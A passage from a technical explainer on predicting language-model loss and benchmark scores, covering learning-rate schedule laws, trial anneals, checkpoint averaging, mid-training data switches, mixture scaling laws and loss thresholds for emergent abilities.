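| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.896 |
| Total | S1 = 10 | S1 = 5.5 | S2 = 4.49 |

The constant schedule has S2 = 0 because its learning rate never falls. With made-up constants L₀ = 2, A = 1, α = 0.5 and C = 0.05, its loss is 2 + 0.316 = 2.316, while the decaying schedule's loss is 2 + 0.426 − 0.224 = 2.202. The decaying schedule's learning rates add up to little more than half as much, which raises its loss by 0.11, but annealing lowers it by 0.224. If C were small enough, the constant schedule would have the lower loss.

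Tissue and colleagues fitted the real constants to a 594-million-parameter model with a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, using one constant and one cosine run of 20,000 steps:

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429/S1^0.550 − 0.411 × S2

This formula then predicted whole loss curves for 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, including one that repeatedly raised the learning rate after lowering it. The average error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 nats. The researchers estimate that fitting the formula takes less than 1% of the compute needed to fit a conventional scaling law, because each run supplies thousands of data points instead of one final loss.

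The constants hold only for one model size, dataset, batch size and peak rate. Tissue and colleagues found that the drop from annealing grows with model size, so a drop measured on a small model underestimates the drop for a large one. They correct for this by multiplying the S2 term by a power of the parameter count. The law also overestimates the gain when the rate is close to zero, since m keeps adding to S2 after the weights have almost stopped moving.

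### Reading three common schedules

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again at the end. A linear schedule lowers it by the same amount at every step. Warmup-stable-decay holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, often over the last 10% to 20% of steps.

Suppose a team has finished 80% of a run and extends the loss curve with a straight line through its values at 60% and 80%. The table applies the fitted law above to three 20,000-step runs with the same peak learning rate and a final learning rate of zero.

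| Schedule | Loss at 60% | Loss at 80% | Straight line to the end | Final loss from the law | Error of the straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 2.890 | 2.853 | 2.816 | 2.840 | 0.024 too low |
| Linear | 2.905 | 2.866 | 2.827 | 2.843 | 0.016 too low |
| Warmup-stable-decay, last 20% annealed | 2.893 | 2.854 | 2.815 | 2.778 | 0.037 too high |

The cosine and warmup-stable-decay runs have almost the same loss at 60% and 80% of training, yet they finish 0.062 nats apart. By 80%, the cosine run has had most of its gain from annealing, and its remaining steps are too small to add much, while the warmup-stable-decay run has yet to start annealing. Replacing the straight line with a correctly curved power law doesn't fix this, because extending the constant-rate part of the law to the end gives a loss of 2.828, which misses the entire late drop of 0.050.

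The errors for cosine and linear schedules are probably larger in practice, because the law exaggerates the gain at learning rates near zero, so the true final losses would be somewhat higher.

Run length also affects which schedule looks best. The same formula predicts that a constant rate beats cosine at 20,000 steps (a loss of 2.828 against 2.840) but loses to it at 60,000 (2.737 against 2.706). Tissue and colleagues saw the same reversal in their experiments. Distance travelled matters more in a short run, but as runs get longer, each extra step adds little and annealing helps more. So when two recipes follow different schedules, the one ahead halfway may well finish behind.

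### The multi-power law

The annealing law implies that the benefit of a sudden cut in the learning rate arrives exponentially, with nearly all of it in hand after about 5,000 steps. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, tested this with runs that held one rate for 8,000 steps and then dropped to a lower one. The loss was still creeping down long after an exponential curve would have levelled off. A power law fitted better, so they replaced the S2 term:

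L(t) = L₀ + A/(S1 + S_W)^α − B × Σ (cut at step k) × G_k

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup. Each cut in the rate is eventually worth B times its size, and G_k is the fraction of that benefit which has arrived by step t:

G_k = 1 − (1 + C × S_k/η_k^γ)^(−β)

Here η_k is the rate just after the cut and S_k is the sum of the rates since then. The team's early tests found that β = 0.4 worked well. With that value, 24% of the benefit has arrived when the product involving C reaches 1, 62% when it reaches 10, and 84% when it reaches 100, so the last part of the benefit takes much more training.

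Luo and colleagues' law has seven constants, while the annealing law has four plus the chosen λ. In the main test, Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to loss curves from three schedules (constant, cosine and one with a single sudden drop), then predicted the curves for other schedules and for runs three times as long. In simpler tests, they fitted their own law to only two curves.

| Model size | Annealing law, average error | Annealing law, worst error | Multi-power law, average error | Multi-power law, worst error |
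| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 million | 0.14% | 0.47% | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% | 0.94% | 0.13% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% | 1.00% | 0.19% | 0.70% |

The multi-power law is more accurate throughout, and the difference is clearest in the worst errors. Both laws get less accurate as the models grow, and 400 million parameters is still very small. Luo and colleagues also tried a 1-billion-parameter model, with good results. They report that the predictions drift in long runs and at high peak learning rates. They suspect this is due to their simplifications, such as ignoring how the learning rate varied before each cut.

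Searching for the schedule with the lowest final loss predicted by the multi-power law produced a constant phase followed by a decay, much like warmup-stable-decay, although the fitting data contained no such schedule. In real runs, this schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than cosine did. On a 400-million-parameter model, it raised LAMBADA accuracy from 46.5% to 48.7%, with smaller gains on most other benchmarks. The same search with the annealing law produces a degenerate schedule, which is a good reason to prefer the multi-power law for schedules far from those used in the fit.

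*Puro-2B* (2026) applies the multi-power law using an effective learning rate for a selected group of weights instead of the learning rate set in the optimizer. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu and colleagues predicted the curves for other schedules from a constant-rate run, using a single fitted constant, 0.21, that worked across model sizes and run lengths. They tested this on small models trained on images.

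### A bound from convex optimization

The two laws above began as formulas that happened to fit. Optimization theory gives similar shapes from first principles, at the price of an unrealistic assumption. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. For such a loss, and for plain stochastic gradient descent, theorists can prove an upper limit on the loss after T steps. With a constant rate η it is approximately:

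floor + D²/(2ηT) + (ηG²/2) × ln T

If the rate instead falls linearly from η to zero, it becomes:

floor + D²/(ηT) + ηG²

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. The first term after the floor, the travel term, shrinks as the weights move, much like the S1 term of the annealing law. The last term comes from noise. Linear decay doubles the travel term because the weights move only half as far, but it removes the factor ln T, which is about 10 at 20,000 steps.

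In *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) calculated this limit for several schedules, each with its best peak rate. In units of DG/√T, the remaining loss is at most 2.00 for linear decay, 2.06 for cosine and 2.16 for warmup-stable-decay with 20% annealing. A constant rate gives 3.15 at 20,000 steps. Linear decay has the lowest limit here, whereas Luo and colleagues' search favoured a long constant phase, probably because they held the peak rate fixed and a schedule that decays throughout needs a higher peak.

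*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots the bound beside the measured loss of a 210-million-parameter language model. The two curves have very similar shapes, including a sudden drop when the warmup-stable-decay schedule starts to lower the learning rate. In the theory, that drop is clear only if the gradients don't shrink towards zero during training.

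They also used the theory to choose settings. It predicted that moving from 20% annealing to a fully linear schedule requires about twice the peak learning rate. A sweep on a 124-million-parameter model matched this prediction, and the linear run ended at a loss of 2.9535 instead of 2.9660. The theory also implies that a team doubling the length of a warmup-stable-decay run should roughly halve the constant rate for the added steps. This change improved the final loss by around 0.01, which would otherwise have taken about 6% more training.

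Schaipp and colleagues compared shapes and gave no percentage error for the loss. Bu, Xu and Mao tested forecasts by estimating the floor, D and G from half the steps of a run and predicting the loss for the other half. Their R², the share of the variation in loss that a forecast accounts for, was at least 0.95 for an image classifier and for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The multi-power law fit more closely, with an R² above 0.997 on unseen schedules.

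The theory's weak points are obvious. Neural networks are not convex, nearly all large runs use other optimizers than plain gradient descent, and an upper limit need not be close to the actual loss. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for why it works so well. It has still proved useful for extending scaling collapse. In the universal scaling law of Bu and colleagues, the shared curve has a formula of its own, proportional to:

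A + 1/(area + Q) + R × (current rate)

The area under the schedule and the current rate are each expressed as a fraction of its maximum, and A, Q and R are fitted constants. In principle, a team that changes its schedule could recalculate the curve without training a new ladder.

### Trial anneals

A team can anneal a copy of its model to find out how good the model is now. It takes a mid-run checkpoint, lowers the learning rate to near zero over a short period of further training, and tests the result. The main run carries on from the original checkpoint at the high rate. This works most naturally with warmup-stable-decay, because the main run doesn't depend on a planned end date.

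Wen and colleagues used a variant that wastes less compute. After each anneal, they raised the learning rate again and continued from the annealed weights, so the main run kept the anneal's progress. In models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, a single run produced annealed models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. These had about the same loss as three separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own length, and a lower loss than models from the usual method of returning to the unannealed checkpoint. Annealing for about 10% of training worked well, and the exact share hardly mattered, provided the anneal didn't begin just after a spike in loss.

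A trial anneal estimates the score a model would get if training stopped at that checkpoint, so a team still has to extrapolate from several of these readings to the planned end of the run. The trial anneals also need to match the final anneal in length and data, and developers often bring in better data for that stage.

The main drawback of trial anneals is the compute they use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) estimates that a 25-trillion-token run like its own could need two trial anneals of 1.5 trillion tokens each and two of 0.5 trillion each, for a total of 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining compute.

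### Averaging recent checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints takes very little compute. If the checkpoints are scattered across the hillsides of a valley in the loss landscape, their average lies closer to the river at the bottom than most of them do.

Averaging checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate comes close to annealing. Suppose a team averages four consecutive checkpoints equally. All four contain the first stretch of updates, three contain the second, two the third and one the fourth. The average therefore includes those updates at strengths of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Unequal weights imitate other decay shapes, and *WSM* (2025) gives a general method for converting a decay schedule into averaging weights. The match is approximate because a model trained at a falling rate would have reached different parameters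 and so computed different updates.

In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team compared averaging checkpoints with annealing the learning rate. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, and split the run into two branches at 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch continued at a constant learning rate for 250 billion tokens while the other annealed. Averaged checkpoints from the constant branch scored well above both branches at first and about the same as the annealed branch later. The team concludes that averaging can stand in for an anneal at any point in training, but this comparison covers only one model, and the result is a chart of average benchmark scores with no error estimate.

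On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaging checkpoints raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 31.1 for a single checkpoint to 36.6, and a 100-billion-parameter model's score from 54.3 to 61.6. A team evaluating a single checkpoint would have underestimated the larger model by about seven points.

Averaging checkpoints can also lower scores early in training, when the weights are still changing quickly and an average that goes too far back includes much worse models. At 204 billion tokens, averaging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave the 13-billion-parameter model a lower score than no averaging. Later in training, the best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for that model and 80 billion for the 100-billion-parameter model. By the end, averaging 15 checkpoints instead of 3 raised the score by nearly a point.

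NVIDIA averaged checkpoints throughout the Nemotron 3 Super run, which held its learning rate constant until 20 trillion tokens and annealed it over the last 5 trillion. At each checkpoint, the company computed averages over the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the best of the three. During the constant phase, these averages scored 2 to 4 points above the single checkpoint across 12 benchmarks, though the gap is slightly inflated because NVIDIA chose the best average using the same benchmarks. The gap narrowed once annealing began, and the two sets of scores largely matched by the end.

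Checkpoint averages approximate short anneals better than long ones. On a smaller model, NVIDIA found that averages beat real anneals of about 500 billion tokens but not anneals of 1 or 1.5 trillion. Its final anneal lasted 5 trillion tokens and began as the run switched to higher-quality data, so an average from the constant-learning-rate phase could not have shown the full gain.

After a complete anneal, little noise is left for checkpoint averaging to remove. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of 22 averages of late checkpoints decisively improved on the single checkpoint already chosen.

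## What happens when the training data changes during the run

NVIDIA began its final anneal just as the run switched to higher-quality data, and most developers now make a similar switch late in training. The switch complicates forecasting because the training losses before and after it are averages over different text, so they don't form one curve. The new data can also raise particular abilities far more than it lowers the loss on general text, which makes a score forecast based on that loss too low.

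### The break in the loss curve

Training loss is a weighted average of the losses on a run's data sources, so when the weights change, the average moves even if the model stays the same. Microsoft AI's base model for MAI-Thinking-1 scored 0.244 bits per byte on held-out code, 0.398 on science and engineering, 0.384 on mathematics and 0.442 on question answering. If its losses on the training data were the same, and all the remaining text had the same loss as question answering, the average would be 0.324 with the main phase's mix and 0.317 with the mid-training mix, a 2.3% drop caused entirely by the new proportions.

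A fixed validation set makes losses from before and after the switch comparable, because the team measures both on the same held-out text. The validation curve may still bend at the switch if the new data resembles the held-out text more or less closely than the old data did, and a law fitted to the earlier part of the run would not predict that bend.

Even with a fixed validation set, average loss is an unreliable guide to task scores. School arithmetic, for example, makes up a tiny share of general text, so a model can get much better at it while the average loss hardly moves.

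### Scores before and after mid-training

The Allen Institute for AI releases the data and checkpoints of its OLMo models, so outsiders can see how mid-training changes the models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports scores for four model sizes after pretraining on 4 to 7 trillion tokens, and again after mid-training on mixes of 50 to 300 billion tokens. The benchmarks include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; DROP, a test of reading comprehension; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

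| Parameters | Average of ten benchmarks | HellaSwag | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 31.9 → 43.7 | 67.5 → 69.5 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 → 62.9 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
| 13 billion | 58.9 → 68.3 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 → 73.3 | 84.2 → 89.7 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

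GSM8K and DROP account for nearly two thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's average gain. After mid-training, that model solved more GSM8K problems than the 32-billion-parameter model had at the end of pretraining, although the larger model had been pretrained on 75% more data.

Mid-training also anneals the learning rate, which raises scores by itself. To separate this effect from that of the new data, the OLMo team annealed the 7-billion-parameter model on several mixes of 50 billion tokens, including one drawn from the original pretraining data. The team measured mathematics on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, which gives a standard error of about 3 points.

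| Data for the anneal | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (pretraining checkpoint) | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original pretraining mix | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text, code and reference works | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web text and mathematics | 62.3 | 52.0 |

Annealing on the old data improved MMLU but not mathematics. Adding mathematics to the mix nearly doubled the GSM8K score and kept the MMLU score within a point of those from the other mixes.

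This effect required very little data. In a shorter trial, the team annealed the same checkpoint, which had already seen 7,000 times as many tokens in pretraining, on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics. The GSM8K score rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while MMLU went from 59.8 to 60.1. The form of the data also mattered. Synthetic problems with solutions in code lowered the GSM8K score to 25.0, while a version rewritten in ordinary language raised it to 65.5, although that trial was also twice as long.

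*Olmo 3* (2025) describes two trial anneals of 100 billion tokens each. One mix left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the other left out question answering and instructions. The first model scored 27.5 on a group of mathematics benchmarks, and the second scored 60.8. The first did better on multiple-choice questions outside science, with 78.1 to the second's 69.6, but scored 0.1 on filling gaps in code, where the second scored 37.7. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss at the end of pretraining, a developer could not have predicted these results from that loss alone.

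Mid-training can also raise scores on tests that the developer did not target. *How2Everything* (2026) introduces How2Bench, a test of writing how-to procedures, and applies it to OLMo 2's checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last fifth of pretraining, then to 22.29 after mid-training.

### Data that resembles the benchmarks

According to Bergsma and colleagues, most language models now either anneal on the training portions of benchmarks or receive special mathematics, code or instruction data late in training. They cite GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 (2024) as examples of annealing on benchmark data. They kept such data out of the late stages of their own Celerity models, partly so that other researchers could compare against models trained without it.

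Training on a benchmark's training questions teaches a model the format and the usual solution steps, even though the test questions are different. OLMo 2's mathematics data included the GSM8K training problems and 7,924 variants of them with different numbers. A jump in the test score after such training reflects both better arithmetic and familiarity with this kind of question.

Test questions leak into training data too. The OLMo 3 team found complete test sets in existing public datasets and compared annealing on cleaned data with annealing on the uncleaned data. The leaks raised scores substantially on some benchmarks, including DROP. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after training on the cleaned data, probably because the leaked copies used a different format from the test.

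Formatting can even reduce a score to zero. When the team included special markers for chat turns in a trial mix, the model printed them in its answers and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. The score fell mostly because the grading software failed to find the answers.

The team keeps question-and-answer data out of the main phase of pretraining. There is too little of it to matter at that scale, and its outsized effect on benchmarks would make other data sources harder to compare. So when a model is benchmarked in the middle of the run, it hasn't yet seen the data that will raise its score most.

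### Repeating scarce data

Good mathematics and specialist text are scarce, so a late mix that uses more of them often has to repeat them. The number of repetitions is

r = h × D_total / D_target

where D_total is the number of training tokens, h the share that comes from the scarce source, and D_target the number of unique tokens in that source. If a source has 1 billion unique tokens and makes up 10% of a 100-billion-token run, the model sees it ten times.

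Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Each run mixed a scarce source, such as German text or mathematics, with plentiful web text. Their law first converts the repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of new text:

D_new = D_target × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

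The fitted constant R controls how quickly repetition loses its value. With a made-up R of 10, four passes are worth 3.6 passes of new text, ten are worth 6.9 and twenty are worth 9.5. No number of passes is worth more than 11. The law then adds the plentiful text and predicts the loss on the scarce type of text:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + v × D_new

L = E + A/D_eff^a + p × h

Here v is the value of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one, and p is a penalty for giving the scarce source a large share.

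In the experiments, the best number of repetitions grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. Earlier work repeated the whole dataset and led to a rule of thumb of about four repetitions. A mixture allows more repetitions because the plentiful source keeps supplying new text. Larger models overfitted after fewer repetitions but still reached a lower loss before overfitting.

The law worked best for extending a run of the same model size. Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of training and predicted the second half, with R² between 0.71 and 0.95 depending on the type of data. For a model larger than any in the fit, R² was 0.65 on German and 0.73 on mathematics. A simpler law that counts repeated tokens as new had R² of 0.59 and 0.71, so modelling repetition added little there, but it helped much more in choosing a data mix. The mixes recommended by the law wasted a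 median of 26% of training tokens compared with the best mix, while those recommended by the simpler law wasted 88%.

The formula cannot reproduce overfitting during a run. If h is fixed, D_eff grows at every step, so the predicted loss always falls. But in the experiments, the loss on heavily repeated text fell and then rose. A team watching a run therefore needs a separate way to detect overfitting.

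Microsoft AI compares two checkpoints and calculates, for each data source, how much of the improvement in validation loss came from tokens with a loss below 0.01, which the model predicts with more than 99% probability. A high share suggests memorization or very repetitive text, so Microsoft AI sets a stricter limit on repeating that source during mid-training. In the main phase, it let no dataset repeat more than eight times.

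In OLMo 2's trials, models trained with one, two and four copies of the mathematics data scored 63.5, 66.0 and 65.0 on the 200-problem GSM8K sample. OLMo 2 concludes that some repetition helps, but the largest difference is five problems, so the scores are better evidence that four copies did no harm than that repetition helped.

### Predicting the loss of an untried mix

A mixture scaling law adds the share of each source to the usual terms for model size and data. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed this form:

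L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^g₁ + C₂h₂^g₂ + …) + A/N^a + B/D^b

Each source has a share h and two fitted constants, C and g. L is the loss on one chosen type of text, so a developer who cares about both code and mathematics fits a separate law for each. In this additive version, the shares don't interact with model size or the amount of data, so the same mix is best at every scale. In a joint version, A and B depend on the shares, so the best mix can change as the model grows.

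Shukor and colleagues fitted both versions to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 20 to 60 mixes at each size. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on new mixes. The 7-billion-parameter run used about 16 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

| Text | Average error, additive law | Average error, joint law |
| --- | --- | --- |
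| C4 (web text) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl (web text) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub (code) | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The errors on web text are about as large as those of good forecasts for a fixed mix, but the errors on code, papers and Wikipedia are several times larger. The joint law is barely better on average, and its errors on code are twice as large. Fitting takes fairly little compute, since about 10 different mixes were enough for four sources and about 20 for six or eight.

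Both laws assume that the mix stays the same throughout training and that no source repeats. A late switch to scarce, high-quality data violates both assumptions, so they are more useful for choosing the main mix than for predicting the effect of mid-training.

### When the better mix depends on scale

Many developers choose a data mix by testing candidates on small models. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the winner unchanged for a large model assumes that the candidates would rank in the same order at that size.

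Microsoft AI found a case where small models and early loss both favored the data mix that finished with the higher loss on science text. For an earlier generation of models, it prepared one mix with about 50% code and another with much more science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mix gave a lower loss on held-out science and engineering text, as expected. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy run was still ahead 25% of the way through, but the curves crossed around the middle of training and the code-heavy run finished with the lower loss.

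The company suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix, or roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, but only 0.3% of the other mix. A small model on a short run could still learn from them, while the large model may have run out of new material in them. This fits the evidence on repetition but is still a hypothesis.

Microsoft AI later retested its leading candidate mixes with about 2.8 times the compute of its earlier mixing experiments, and the best mix stayed the same. That increase is small compared with the gap to the final run. The small mixing models had at most 4 billion active parameters, while the final model had 35 billion. At equal tokens per parameter, the final run would need about 75 times as much compute as the largest small mixing model.

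### Planned and improvised switches

A team that plans the switch in advance can include it in the scaling ladder by changing the data at the same fraction of every small model's run and tracking the loss on one fixed validation set. The shared curve then includes the bend at the switch, and the end-point law describes models that have completed both stages.

Microsoft AI gives its small models a smaller sample of each source so that they repeat data as often as the large run does. The final run drew on about 300 billion unique mathematics tokens, so a small model trained on 1% as many tokens as the final run would get a pool of 3 billion. Some error will remain, because larger models overfit after fewer repetitions.

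The effect of a data change on benchmark scores is harder to test on small models, which may perform at chance on the benchmarks of interest. The OLMo 3 team instead ran trials on checkpoints from the main run while it was still going. To test a single source, it typically annealed on 5 billion tokens of that source and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with annealing on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It then included promising sources in five rounds of full 100-billion-token trial runs.

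In rehearsal, the model trained on the fifth-round mix scored 57.1 on mathematics and 27.7 on code. The finished 7-billion-parameter model, which had more pretraining and an extra stage on long documents, scored 54.7 and 30.7. These errors of up to 3 points are small compared with the 33-point gap in mathematics between the two skewed mixes. But the 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 and 39.7 with the same recipe, so a rehearsal at one size doesn't predict the score at another.

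Chance also adds some error. Two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model with different random seeds ended 1.3 points apart on mathematics, and averaging their weights produced a model that scored 1.6 points above the better run and 2.9 above the worse. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging three models trained on variants of OLMo 3's mix also produced a model that beat each of them. A forecast from a single rehearsal would miss the gain from averaging.

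If a team chooses its new data during the run, none of the runs in the ladder will include that switch. The validation loss is still comparable across the change, and the team can fit a new curve after it, but a short mid-training stage may be nearly over by the time the fit is reliable. Without a trial anneal on the new data, the loss history gives almost no information about the benchmark scores. OLMo 2's short anneals all started from one checkpoint with a GSM8K score of 28.5 and ended with scores from 25 to 70, depending on the data.

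## Evidence that abilities appear at particular loss levels

Loss on general text predicts benchmark scores poorly when the data mix changes, but much better when it stays fixed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one corpus, with one tokenizer and one architecture, to test whether models with the same loss get the same benchmark scores. They might not, because few of the tokens used to calculate the average loss resemble benchmark answers.

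### One curve for each benchmark

The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion, and the team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The corpus was four parts English to one part Chinese. The team tested every checkpoint on six English datasets and six similar Chinese ones.

On each dataset, checkpoints from three model sizes fell on the same curve when score was plotted against loss. A small model late in its run and a large model early in its run got the same score if they had the same loss. Plotting score against training compute instead gave separate curves for the three sizes on most tasks.

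Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a complete cosine schedule. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores also largely fell on common curves of score against loss, and their mid-run checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter. This suggests that, on these benchmarks, the high learning rate of a mid-run checkpoint worsens its loss and its scores together.

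The table gives the correlations between loss and score for the three main models. Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently a lower loss goes with a higher score, and Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Both are −1 for a perfect relationship.

| Task | English dataset | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese dataset | Spearman | Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
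| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Resolving pronouns | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Exams | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| Math word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

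Results from two outside model families mostly support the link between loss and task performance. For Pythia, Du and colleagues computed the loss of the released checkpoints and found that, on each of six tasks, the checkpoints fell on a single curve of score against loss. For Meta's first LLaMA models, they read losses and scores off published charts. The points for the models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters fell on the same curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at the same loss. It did so only at losses above 1.8, in the first 10% of its training tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta had smoothed the plotted curves, which would distort the earliest points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

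### The threshold at 2.2

On eight of the 12 datasets, scores rose from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, all three models scored at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose gradually. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question.

Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks that improve late are harder. RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many subjects.

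The evidence for the threshold is much weaker than the evidence for the shared curves, because it comes from three training runs on one corpus. The 28 smaller models never rose clearly above chance on the four late tasks, nor did the largest Pythia model on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta released no intermediate LLaMA checkpoints to test. Du and colleagues did find similar turning points on three tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests, but in the same three models. A shared threshold across the four datasets is also less surprising given that GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K and C-Eval is the Chinese counterpart of MMLU. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to this corpus and tokenizer and does not carry over to other model families.

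### From a loss threshold to a model size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. But size does not reliably indicate whether a model has an ability. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better data.

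Du and colleagues therefore replaced size with loss. In their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Counting random guessing as zero, the score is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the loss threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. For a fixed number of training tokens, loss depends on the number of parameters N:

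L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of data, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability appears once L(N) is below η, so (N₀/N)^α must be less than η − L∞. Solving for N gives the minimum size:

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

An illustration can use the constants from the corrected Chinchilla law. That law was fitted on a different corpus from the one behind the 2.2 threshold, so the threshold is only illustrative here.

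| Training tokens | Loss of an infinitely large model | Smallest model with a loss below 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 2.015 | 6.6 billion parameters |
| 300 billion | 1.949 | 2.8 billion parameters |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.892 | 1.5 billion parameters |

The model size at which the ability appears changes by a factor of four, while the loss threshold stays the same. This explains how an ability can seem to require a large model in one family yet appear in a much smaller model in another. With fewer than about 16 billion training tokens, no model of any size would reach the threshold.

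### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires n correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p = exp(−task loss). If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, then

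chance of a fully correct answer = p^n

expected number of wrong tokens = n × (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to a five-token answer, with the task loss halving at each step.

| Loss per answer token | One token correct | All five correct | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 13.5% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 8.2% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 77.9% | 28.7% | 1.1 |
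| 0.125 | 88.2% | 53.5% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would almost certainly score exactly zero on a test with 1,000 problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the improvement with model size looked smooth, and with larger test sets they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Some of the sudden jumps in these abilities in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

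Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to measure arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the charts from the larger tests use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. Scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and a translation test, jumped even under metrics that give partial credit.

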